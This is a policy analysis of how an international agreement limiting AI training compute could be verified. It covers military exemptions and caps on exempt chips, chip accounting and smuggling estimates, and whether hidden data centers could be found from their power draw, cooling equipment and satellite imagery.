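Any estimate of how much an exemption would leave out has to separate computing that runs finished AI models from computing that could train new ones. The chips may be identical, and the main difference is how they are connected. Answering a user's question takes one small group of chips, which hardly needs to communicate with other groups. A large training run needs a fast and expensive network that links all its chips. Newer training methods blur this distinction. In one common technique, a model produces large numbers of practice answers, which is much the same work as serving users, and the developers then adjust the model toward the better answers.

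American intelligence agencies want far more chips than they have. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from May, describes a secret $9 billion request to obtain advanced chips for them. It cites mostly unnamed current and former officials, and the White House would not discuss the request. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was already moving $800 million from other uses to get computing capacity sooner. Part of the $9 billion is for data centers with enough power and liquid cooling to support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Without those chips, the CIA, the National Security Agency and others could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks.

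The officials spoke of testing and deploying models that companies had already trained. Nothing in the report suggests that the agencies intend to train a frontier model, one at the level of the best that exist, but the hardware would allow it. Half the $9 billion would buy 150,000 H100-equivalents at $30,000 each. Working as one cluster at 40 percent efficiency, these could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nineteen days. The agencies would probably spread the chips over several secure sites and use them to answer analysts' questions, but a foreign government could not confirm that from a budget figure.

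The Philadelphia Inquirer also shows why companies cannot easily or quickly turn a civilian data center into a real classified one. The secure cloud is physically separate from other networks and has stricter rules. A government that only wanted to keep inspectors out could skip the conversion and just label a civilian site as classified. An agreement could make that harder by granting the exemption only to sites that already meet published standards for classified work.

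At least one American government machine is already large enough to train a frontier model. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, runs classified simulations for the nuclear weapons program. It has more than 44,000 processors, each about as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in training. At 40 percent efficiency, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two months, though it was designed for physics and might be less efficient at training. An agreement that exempted nuclear weapons laboratories would also exempt El Capitan.

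In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, for AI data centers that private companies would build. Later that year the Air Force invited companies to lease land on five of its bases for the same purpose. Most of the computing at these sites could be entirely commercial, but an agreement that exempted every building on a military base would exempt these data centers because of their location.

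The best public evidence on China comes from the procurement documents of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have read thousands of AI-related requests that the PLA published over three years. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they find that the army mostly adopts models from commercial developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Units asked for systems to translate text, analyze flight paths, control groups of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, China's most capable models come from its companies, not the state.

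The chip orders they describe are small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which American rules bar it from buying, for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Those chips would need almost 500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A request from July 2024 was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia chips. Eighteen servers with 64 cores each (the processing units inside an ordinary processor) would deliver that many core-hours in a year.

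McFaul and Bresnick say their documents can't be used to estimate how much computing the PLA has, and an army is unlikely to advertise its most secret purchases. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, cites a New York Times report that units working on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games had sought Nvidia chips. The brief adds that a growing share of the army's processors come from Huawei. Smuggled chips would appear in neither American sales records nor honest Chinese declarations (see "How many AI chips a state could keep off the books").

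The public record therefore suggests that the two militaries mainly run models developed by others, which makes a state-owned training program look unlikely today. Neither government gains much by duplicating what its companies already do, but an AI agreement could change that. If the agreement limited companies' training, an exempt military site would be the only legal place to exceed the limit, and engineers who know how to do so would be looking for work. A government could also continue training a permitted civilian model there, which takes less computing than training a new one from scratch.

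An exemption based on state ownership would apply particularly unevenly across countries. American agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's servers, so the exemption would do little for them. In China, state-owned telecommunications companies sell cloud computing to ordinary customers, and the exemption would cover all of it.

### The case for secrecy and the reply to it

Defense officials have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their computers. The number of chips an agency has limits how many intercepted messages it can read or targets it can analyze, so a rival that knew the number would learn what the agency cannot do. An enemy that knew where the computers were would know where to strike. Classified networks never connect to the public internet, and any monitoring device that a foreign power helped design could give that power a way in. Security concerns now extend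 to frontier models and the data centers behind them. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 directs the agencies to guard both from foreign adversaries and to work more closely with AI companies.

Officials can also make the argument that prevailed when governments drafted paragraph 14. They would say that if an agreement permits military AI below some limit, another state should not approve or refuse particular military projects, because that would give it a veto over a country's defense when the agreement was meant to limit dangerous training.

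The argument against an unchecked exemption is that it defeats the purpose of the limit. If a state can exempt any number of chips without reporting how many, the agreement restrains only the computing that the state chooses not to exempt. Its rival knows this and has to plan for the worst. Each side then has a reason to build an exempt program in case the other has one, and only civilian companies remain restricted.

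Both arguments are sound, but they concern different information. The officials have a very strong case for hiding what the chips are computing, a fairly strong one for hiding where they are, and a weaker one for hiding the total. Reporters learned the size of the American intelligence request before Congress had voted on it, and the PLA advertises many of its own purchases. A rival would learn more from a total checked by inspectors than from such fragments, but far less than from seeing the work. The reply requires only that somebody can limit how large the work gets, not that anyone see it.

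### Four ways to write the clause

The strictest option is to have no military exemption. Military chips would fall under the same limits and inspections as all others, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, so nobody could avoid the rules by labeling chips as military. However, governments with large classified programs might not sign, or might sign and secretly continue programs that an exemption would have allowed.

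Drafters could instead exempt military uses but count every chip, much as paragraph 14 requires a state to report its unsafeguarded uranium. Inspectors might never need to enter a base, because they could record each chip's serial number when it leaves the factory or dealer, note that it went to the armed forces, and require its return at the end of its life so that nobody could list a working chip as scrap. A state could then no longer explain missing chips by saying they are on a base closed to inspectors. Although the count would not stop training at exempt sites, it would give the other parties an upper bound on what those sites could train.

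A capped allowance adds a ceiling to the count. Nuclear safeguards contain a precedent for this besides the submarine clause. At a state's request, the IAEA must exempt small amounts of nuclear material, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium. The rule weights uranium by how useful it would be for a bomb, so five kilograms enriched to 20 percent count as one, and so do eighty kilograms enriched to 5 percent. Counting chips in H100-equivalents similarly weights them by computing power. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly what a first bomb would take, so the exemption is an eighth of that amount. A military computing allowance should likewise be well below the smallest cluster that could break the limit.

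The most ambitious design would let inspectors confirm the type or size of the computing work without seeing its content. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may still have to cover those uses. It proposes special-purpose monitoring hardware inside data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust. The monitors would collect evidence of what the chips had done, and the trusted center would analyze it and release only whether the work followed the rules.

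Nobody could verify rules on military AI today. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on data center computing after about five years of serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then. Chips in a weapon such as a drone are harder to inspect because they move with it into battle. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors who check a military cluster in its own building, far from bombers and code rooms, are less likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

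### What a 5 percent allowance would permit

Five percent sounds like a modest allowance. Whether it is depends on how many chips a state has and on the limit it must not break. The smallest cluster that can break a limit of C operations in t seconds is

N = C / (s × u × t)

where s is the speed of one H100, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and u is the share of that speed achieved in practice, again 40 percent. For a limit of 10²⁶ and a run of ninety days, or 7.8 million seconds, N is about 32,000 chips. If the military can wait a year, about 7,900 are enough.

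Now take a state with one million H100-equivalents and a 5 percent military allowance, which comes to 50,000.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed to break it in 90 days | Chips needed in one year | Time the 50,000 exempt chips would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | 58 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 790 | 6 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 79 | 14 hours |

The allowance is more than six times the size of the smallest cluster that could break even the loosest of these limits within a year. The exempt chips could break the strictest limit in less than a day. The allowance would have to be under 0.8 percent to rule out a run of 10²⁶ within a year.

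A percentage is also the wrong kind of cap because it exempts more chips in states that have more. A state with 100,000 chips would get 5,000 exempt ones, which would need about nineteen months to reach 10²⁶, while a state with four million would get 200,000, which would need about two weeks. The cap would barely constrain the larger state, and it would loosen every year as national stocks grew. The nuclear exemption avoids this because its limit is a fixed weight that is the same for every country. An AI cap with the same margin, an eighth of the smallest cluster that could reach 10²⁶ in a year, would be about 1,000 chips. The parties would have to lower it whenever better training methods reduced the computing that a dangerous system needs.

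A cap of a thousand chips would more than cover the Chinese laboratory that wanted sixteen, but it is less than 1 percent of what $9 billion might buy for American intelligence agencies. The agencies' demand for chips to run models is therefore far greater than any cap that would prevent forbidden training by itself.

An agreement could restrict how exempt chips are connected as well as how many there are. Scher and Thiergart's cap on the outside connection of each group of 128 chips would suit military sites that only run models. One such group, working alone, would need about 62 years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an agency could give its analysts 150,000 chips without having a cluster able to break the limit. The same group would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only seven and a half months, so an agreement with that lower limit would need much smaller groups. Technicians from both sides could build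 and seal the racks before delivery. Inspectors could later choose a few at random and have them wiped of data and brought out to the gate, to check whether anyone had opened them.

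## How many AI chips a state could keep off the books

A cap on exempt chips, or a claim that a state has hidden very few, is only as reliable as the chip count behind it. Inspectors would get that count from chip accounting, which works like a warehouse stock-take.

### The sum and its margin of error

For the world as a whole the calculation is

M = S + P − R − D

S is the number of chips that existed when the agreement took effect, P is the number produced since then, R is the number retired, D is the number inspectors have accounted for at declared facilities, and M is the number missing. For a single state, inspectors would also add imports and subtract exports.

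In the following invented example, the agreement has been in force for a year. Each margin of error contains the true figure 19 times out of 20.

| Item | Best estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20,000,000 | ±600,000 (3%) |
| Production during the year | 10,000,000 | ±100,000 (1%) |
| Retired chips | 1,000,000 | ±200,000 (20%) |
| Declared and inspected chips | 28,600,000 | negligible |
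| Missing chips | 400,000 | ±640,000 |

If the errors are independent, the margin of error on the result is the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is about 640,000. With an estimate of 400,000 missing chips, the true number could be anywhere from zero to just over a million, so inspectors could not accuse anyone on this evidence alone. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the opening stock. Knowing that figure exactly would reduce the margin to about 220,000, while knowing production and retirements exactly would only reduce it to 600,000.

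Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because each chip is a single object that can carry a serial number. Inspectors have to weigh and sample nuclear material, some of which sticks to pipes and filters. Errors in a chip count come mostly from missing or false records, and an inspector with a complete list of serial numbers could ask to see a particular chip.

A state might declare chips that it had already moved to a hidden site. Inspectors could catch this without examining every chip. If 1 percent of the chips on a list are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1 percent are missing, which would be 1,000 chips at a site with a million, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

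### Why 1 percent means more chips each year

As the world's stock of chips grows, a 1 percent error could hide more of them, but a ninety-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP still takes only about 32,000 H100-equivalents. The last column of this table shows the smallest error that could hide that many.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 1% of the stock | Error that could hide 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200,000 | 0.16% |
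| 50 million | 500,000 | 0.064% |
| 200 million | 2,000,000 | 0.016% |

The top row is close to the stock at the end of 2025, and the bottom row is what the AI Futures Project assumes for the start of 2029 in its Plan A scenario. Inspectors would have to become ten times more accurate over that period just to rule out a hidden cluster of the same size. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, about 320 chips could reach it in ninety days, and no plausible count of the world's chips would be accurate enough to rule out a hidden cluster that small.

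Counting chips could still set a useful upper limit on a covert project. If the danger depends on how a hidden project compares with the open ones, hiding a constant 1 percent of chips is no worse in 2029 than in 2025 (see "What a hidden project could achieve, and what its discovery would change"). Plan A relies on that comparison, but an agreement that bans training above a fixed threshold cannot.

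### A supply chain with few factories

New chips are the easiest part of the calculation to get right because so few companies can make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) attributes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips to one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes similar bottlenecks at other steps. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one device.

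Newcomers struggle to enter chipmaking because each step is expensive and takes years to master. An advanced lithography machine costs well over $100 million, and even with one, most of a factory's chips can be defective until its engineers have refined hundreds of processing steps.

Inspectors could check the separate suppliers' figures against one another. Suppose a chip needs eight stacks of memory and the memory companies ship 80 million stacks. The packaging plants can then finish no more than 10 million chips. If the plants report 9 million, they have to account for the other 8 million stacks. To hide the extra million chips, a state would have to falsify the records of companies in several countries.

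Koopmanschap and Barten propose three rules for new chips. Inspectors would track each one from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility, governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and factories that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. If these rules worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten judge the rules technically feasible today, but do not consider whether governments or companies would accept them.

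Tracking has to begin before a chip is finished. *The H20 Problem*, published by IFP, an American think tank that favors tighter export controls, reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced dies from TSMC. A die is the unpackaged piece of silicon that holds a processor's circuits. An inspector who counted only finished chips leaving Nvidia's suppliers would have missed these dies.

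### Chips made at home

Foreign suppliers' records don't cover the chips that a state makes itself, and outside estimates of how many AI chips China makes already vary widely. The National (2025) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month that year. It contrasts this with an assessment by Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025. The two figures measure different things, since SMIC also uses its advanced wafers for phone processors, and an inspector would need to know how many wafers went to each use.

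Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports a much higher estimate from CSIS, a Washington think tank, which calculated that Huawei could produce as many as a million Ascend 910C chips. About 75 percent survive packaging, which leaves 750,000. Each 910C contains two dies, so the two million dies from TSMC would be enough for the full million chips. Dies made by TSMC rather than by Chinese factories may therefore account for part of the gap between 200,000 and 750,000.

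A factory could also hide chips by understating its yield, the share of chips that work. If a plant packages a million chips and 750,000 work, it could tell inspectors that only 60 percent passed, remove 150,000 working chips and list them as scrap. Inspectors could prevent this by watching the final tests and counting the rejects before they are crushed. Without that access, they could not easily tell a false yield from a real drop. According to Wccftech, CSIS put SMIC's yield of fully functional 7-nanometer chips at only 20 percent, with plans to raise it, so inspectors would have no stable rate to compare against.

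For now, the quality of China's chips limits how much computing power it could produce in secret. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, finds that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projects that the ratio will reach seventeen by 2027. A hidden batch of Huawei's Ascend chips would therefore match the computing power of a much smaller number of the newest Nvidia chips. However, the ratio does not measure how many chips China makes, and AI Central, a newsletter, reports that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometer capacity in 2026. A state that needs a fixed amount of computing can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but it then needs a larger building and more electricity.

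A secret factory is a less likely source. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a frontier AI chip factory in secret today, because it would be too large and complex. Hiding a factory would be easier if older, simpler chips were enough for a forbidden system, but they expect the factory would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied. A government with a known factory would do better to falsify its production figures. Chinese inspectors would have to worry about false figures from factories in the United States too.

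### What smugglers have moved so far

The best evidence on how many chips can disappear from the records comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but brokers have supplied Chinese buyers anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing and about 3 percent of the world's, which implies totals of roughly two million and 22 million H100-equivalents, respectively.

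Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, combined two methods to make the estimate. One starts outside China, counting chips that indictments and press investigations allege left lawful channels. The alleged total is almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of it, and the smallest case involves six chips.

In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million of these servers reached China, but not that the rest did.

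The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia's own survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors, a gap of about 50,000. The gap does not show where the missing processors went, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

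Epoch AI then reduces the total for false or exaggerated allegations and increases it for unreported smuggling. If 130,000 of the alleged units really reached China and investigators had detected a quarter of all smuggling, Epoch AI's median assumption, the true total would be 520,000. At a detection rate of 80 percent it would be about 160,000, and at 10 percent it would be 1.3 million. Epoch AI's main text gives this 10 to 80 percent range, although one of its notes puts the upper end at 60 percent. The detection rate affects the result more than any other number in the calculation, and Epoch AI based its median partly on an analogy with how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

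The other method estimates sales by dealers in China, where selling the chips is not illegal and dealers advertise them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by yearly sales per dealer, then adds an allowance for chips imported without a dealer. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Using values near the middle of those ranges, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. If dealers handled 82 percent of the trade, the total including direct imports would be about 146,000. A few very large dealers could raise it considerably.

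The estimate based on allegations has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the estimate based on dealers has a median of 700,000. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but both sets of evidence may include some of the same chips. Averaging the two estimates also makes the final interval narrower than the interval from either method.

Earlier estimates are similar but provide little independent confirmation. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000, but Epoch adapted its dealer method from CNAS. The newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure in making its estimate.

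Documents that name individual chips reveal far fewer of them. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At about $30,000 per chip, the average price in the university and institute purchases, those shipments would contain about 440 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

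The records are more useful for showing how buyers disguise a purchase. The universities bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a facial recognition server that Minzu University of China sought as part of a "smart classroom" project. An inspector looking for AI chip orders would therefore also have to read contracts for classroom equipment.

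### Chips with a known owner and no known address

Tracing a chip to the company that owns it is much easier than finding the building it is in. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources connect 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. But the data centers Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 percent of the total, about three million chips.

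That leaves some 17 million chips without a published address. Most of them are not hidden. Epoch AI's search covered only data centers large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, and a government could order the owners to say where the rest are. The figure is therefore consistent with the claim, reported by Rodriguez and Cox, that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that states could declare, but it shows that public research is far from confirming that claim.

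Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is probably generous for private smugglers, since the unexplained chips belong to many different owners. It is less convincing for a government, which could also take chips whose owners are known. Alibaba, for example, could hand chips to the army and still list them as its own.

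### Why a state is not a smuggler

Smuggling figures may overstate how many chips a government could hide. The Chinese owner of a smuggled chip may run it openly in an ordinary data center. If China joined an agreement and declared that data center, inspectors would find the chip. Smuggled chips are also widely dispersed. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. To use them for a single large training run, a government would have to collect them from many buyers, each of whom would know that the chips were gone.

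A treaty would also allow much closer checks, because its inspectors could demand to see a chip, whereas American export officials have limited powers once it is abroad. A government caught hiding chips would risk losing the whole agreement, which is a far heavier penalty than a company's fine.

A government could also hide chips that were never smuggled. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power was imported legally or made in China. Beijing could order the owners to leave some of it out of their declarations and have customs and tax officials make their records match. Chips hidden this way would not appear in foreign prosecutions or dealers' advertisements, where Epoch AI found its evidence. McFaul and Bresnick found that the Chinese military has also acquired restricted American chips, so private smuggling is not entirely separate from the state.

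Late discovery would also matter more under a treaty than in a smuggling case. Epoch AI can assume a fairly high detection rate because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. A prosecutor who uncovers last year's smuggling has still succeeded, but for the other party to an AI agreement, the same discovery may mean that the chips have been training a forbidden system for a year.

### Plan A's estimate of a state effort

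Plan A's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in an online discussion of the plan, estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent interval, and it assumes that the United States carries out its own part of the plan competently.

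A state that plans to cheat has reason to start a year before the deal takes effect. Inspectors have no right to see anything before then, and any chip the state can remove from the records distorts the estimate of its opening stock, which is already the least certain figure in the calculation.

Three other numbers from Plan A are easy to confuse with this interval. The table converts them all to a common base, the 200 million H100-equivalents that the scenario assumes for the start of 2029.

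| Plan A's figure | What it describes | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% located | Existing chips that governments could trace | 3 million left untraced | 1.5% |
| 0.1% to 1.4% | Chips a Chinese effort could divert without unambiguous evidence | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| 1.5 million | Median size of a secret project, before accounting for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
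| 500,000 | Size of the covert project in one branch of the story | 500,000 | 0.25% |

The reader who quoted the passage gave its median as 1.5 million chips, and a member of the team replied that this was "before accounting for detection". The interval already excludes efforts that produce unambiguous evidence during the diversion, so the reply probably refers to the chance that someone finds the project once it is running. The branch with 500,000 chips is a choice made for the story, and that number is a third of the median.

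Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5 percent first to all existing chips and later to China's alone. Based on stocks at the end of 2025, 1.5 percent of the world's computing would be about 330,000 H100-equivalents, while 1.5 percent of China's would be about 30,000. If China hid the larger amount, the United States would have located only about 84 percent of China's computing. The quoted interval refers to the world's stock, so the larger number is the better one for planning.

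Recent smuggling makes the estimate look somewhat optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2 percent of the world's stock at the end of that year, which is more than the top of Plan A's interval. As far as anyone has shown, companies and brokers did this without a coordinated government campaign. The comparison is not exact, because some of those shipments left evidence, and Plan A expects much stricter enforcement than the United States managed in 2025. But the interval holds only if that enforcement is in place before the Chinese effort begins, which would be a year before any agreement.

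Governments could reduce the problem by registering chips before they reach a deal. If a reliable register of every new chip began when the world had 50 million H100-equivalents, a 3 percent error in counting the older stock would leave 1.5 million in doubt, compared with six million if it began at 200 million. The United States could start with the chips its own companies design, but China would have to trust the register, so the factories would need to keep records that Chinese inspectors could later check.

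## Whether a hidden data center could be found by its power, heat and buildings

Chips missing from the register still use electricity and give off heat, and a hundred thousand of them need a large building, a heavy power supply and cooling equipment. Astral Codex Ten relies on this in explaining Plan A, since giant AI data centers use whole power plants' worth of electricity. A hidden cluster could be far smaller, and the chance of finding it depends heavily on its size.

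### What a data center cannot do without

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) therefore has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how data centers and their equipment look from above. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area and has a flat, often white roof. Nearby there may be a substation, which looks like an open concrete lot with steel frames and transformers, and rows of narrow boxes that hold backup diesel generators. Some sites also have gas turbines with round exhaust stacks. Cooling towers appear as blocks topped with fans several feet across, while air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with grids of small fans. A warehouse can have just as large a roof, but truck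 bays line its edges instead of cooling and power equipment.

Satellites can also photograph a data center's cleared ground, foundations and steel frame during construction. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold.

Baker and colleagues point out that data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips, so the suppliers' public statements and private records could also reveal an undeclared site.

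### How much power a hidden cluster would draw

Estimates of the power drawn by 100,000 H100s depend on which equipment they include. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with their servers and network. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 10 MW per 10,000 chips, or 100 MW in total. A middle figure is 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the covert project of 500,000 H100-equivalents in one branch of Plan A's story would draw 650 MW.

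Newer chips do the same work with less electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. The table shows how much power 500,000 H100-equivalents would need at that rate and at an assumed faster rate of 60 percent.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 650 MW | 460 MW | 330 MW | 240 MW |
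| 1.6-fold | 650 MW | 410 MW | 250 MW | 160 MW |

The faster rate is plausible for a site that keeps buying the newest chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, not counting cooling, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44 in two years, an efficiency gain of about 1.65-fold a year. This projection covers one company that designs its own chips, so it is weak evidence about what a covert project could buy.

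A covert project would get these power savings only if it could obtain new chips, which inspectors would be tracking from the factory. The easiest chips to divert are those already in circulation when the agreement takes effect, and their power use will not fall.

Large data centers are becoming more common. The leading sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.5 million by November 2026. A site drawing 160 MW would have ranked among the world's largest AI data centers in 2024 but may be one of hundreds by 2029.

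### What satellite pictures have shown so far

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, tested satellite pictures on two known sites. One was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun. A picture from the day before shows a site outline and disturbed ground, so the claim was true. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and what appears to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

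The other site was Colossus, an xAI data center in Memphis with 200,000 chips. The local utility had published the capacity of one large substation, 150 MW. Pictures showed another of about the same size, suggesting a further 150 MW, which the utility later confirmed. Epoch AI separately used the cooling equipment to estimate the site's capacity at 200 to 500 MW, against a published 300 MW. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that range corresponds to about 150,000 to 385,000 H100-equivalents. Pictures of a known site can therefore establish its rough size but not its chip count.

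Aerial photographs of Colossus in April 2025 also exposed a breach of its permits, showing 35 gas turbines when xAI had permission for 15. Someone had commissioned the flight to check the turbines. A foreign government would not have that access to another state's airspace, but a good satellite image could also have shown the turbines.

In both cases the analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centers whose location isn't already known, because even a very large hall may look too generic. A picture of the Ajman site from May 2024, months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, which could have been the start of many kinds of building.

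Once another source raises suspicion about a building, analysts can check archived pictures from the months when its foundations were open. A state that finished construction before an agreement took effect could not remove those pictures from other countries' files.

Infrared satellites could add evidence about whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. They think both visual and infrared satellites could be ready for this work within a year, but doubt that visual pictures would distinguish AI data centers from others. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes thermal pictures at 3.5-meter resolution, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be fine enough to show useful detail on buildings. The Federation tested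 ordinary pictures of data centers but left a similar test of HotSat-2 for future work, and nobody has published one yet.

### Detection by size

Koopmanschap and Barten studied how much weaker the signs are at smaller facilities. The table lists their findings for sites that nobody has tried to hide, along with the largest training run that each site's chips could complete in about 290 days at 40 percent efficiency.

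| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Largest run in 290 days | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 10²⁷ FLOP | Good |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | The same equipment, on a smaller building | 10²⁶ FLOP | Fairly good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 10²⁵ FLOP | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 10²⁴ FLOP | No distinctive outside sign |

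Cooling equipment explains why the chance of detection drops sharply below 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or other equipment that is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings no larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-meter building looks odd. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container, with air-conditioning units like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

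The figure of 10 MW rests on a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below. This result is compatible with the Federation's doubts about finding sites from scratch, because it measures only the share of real data centers that the program recognized. The success of a search across a whole country also depends on how many warehouses and factories the program would flag by mistake.

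Deliberate concealment makes a data center of any size less likely to be found. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they do not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000. They also say that what is possible under concealment is highly uncertain, because intelligence agencies may have methods unknown to open researchers.

They conclude from this that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute threshold drops. Enforcers also have to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work and keep new chips from leaving the system. Inspectors already know about these chips and can track them one by one, so a lower threshold makes both jobs more expensive but not impossible. Inspectors can find a hidden cluster only by the signs it gives off, and a smaller cluster gives off fewer signs and resembles far more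 ordinary buildings.

Physical searches would therefore offer real protection to an agreement with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and very little to one with a limit of 10²⁴, the level in MIRI's draft. Better training methods make searches less effective for every agreement, because a smaller cluster can then produce the same dangerous system.

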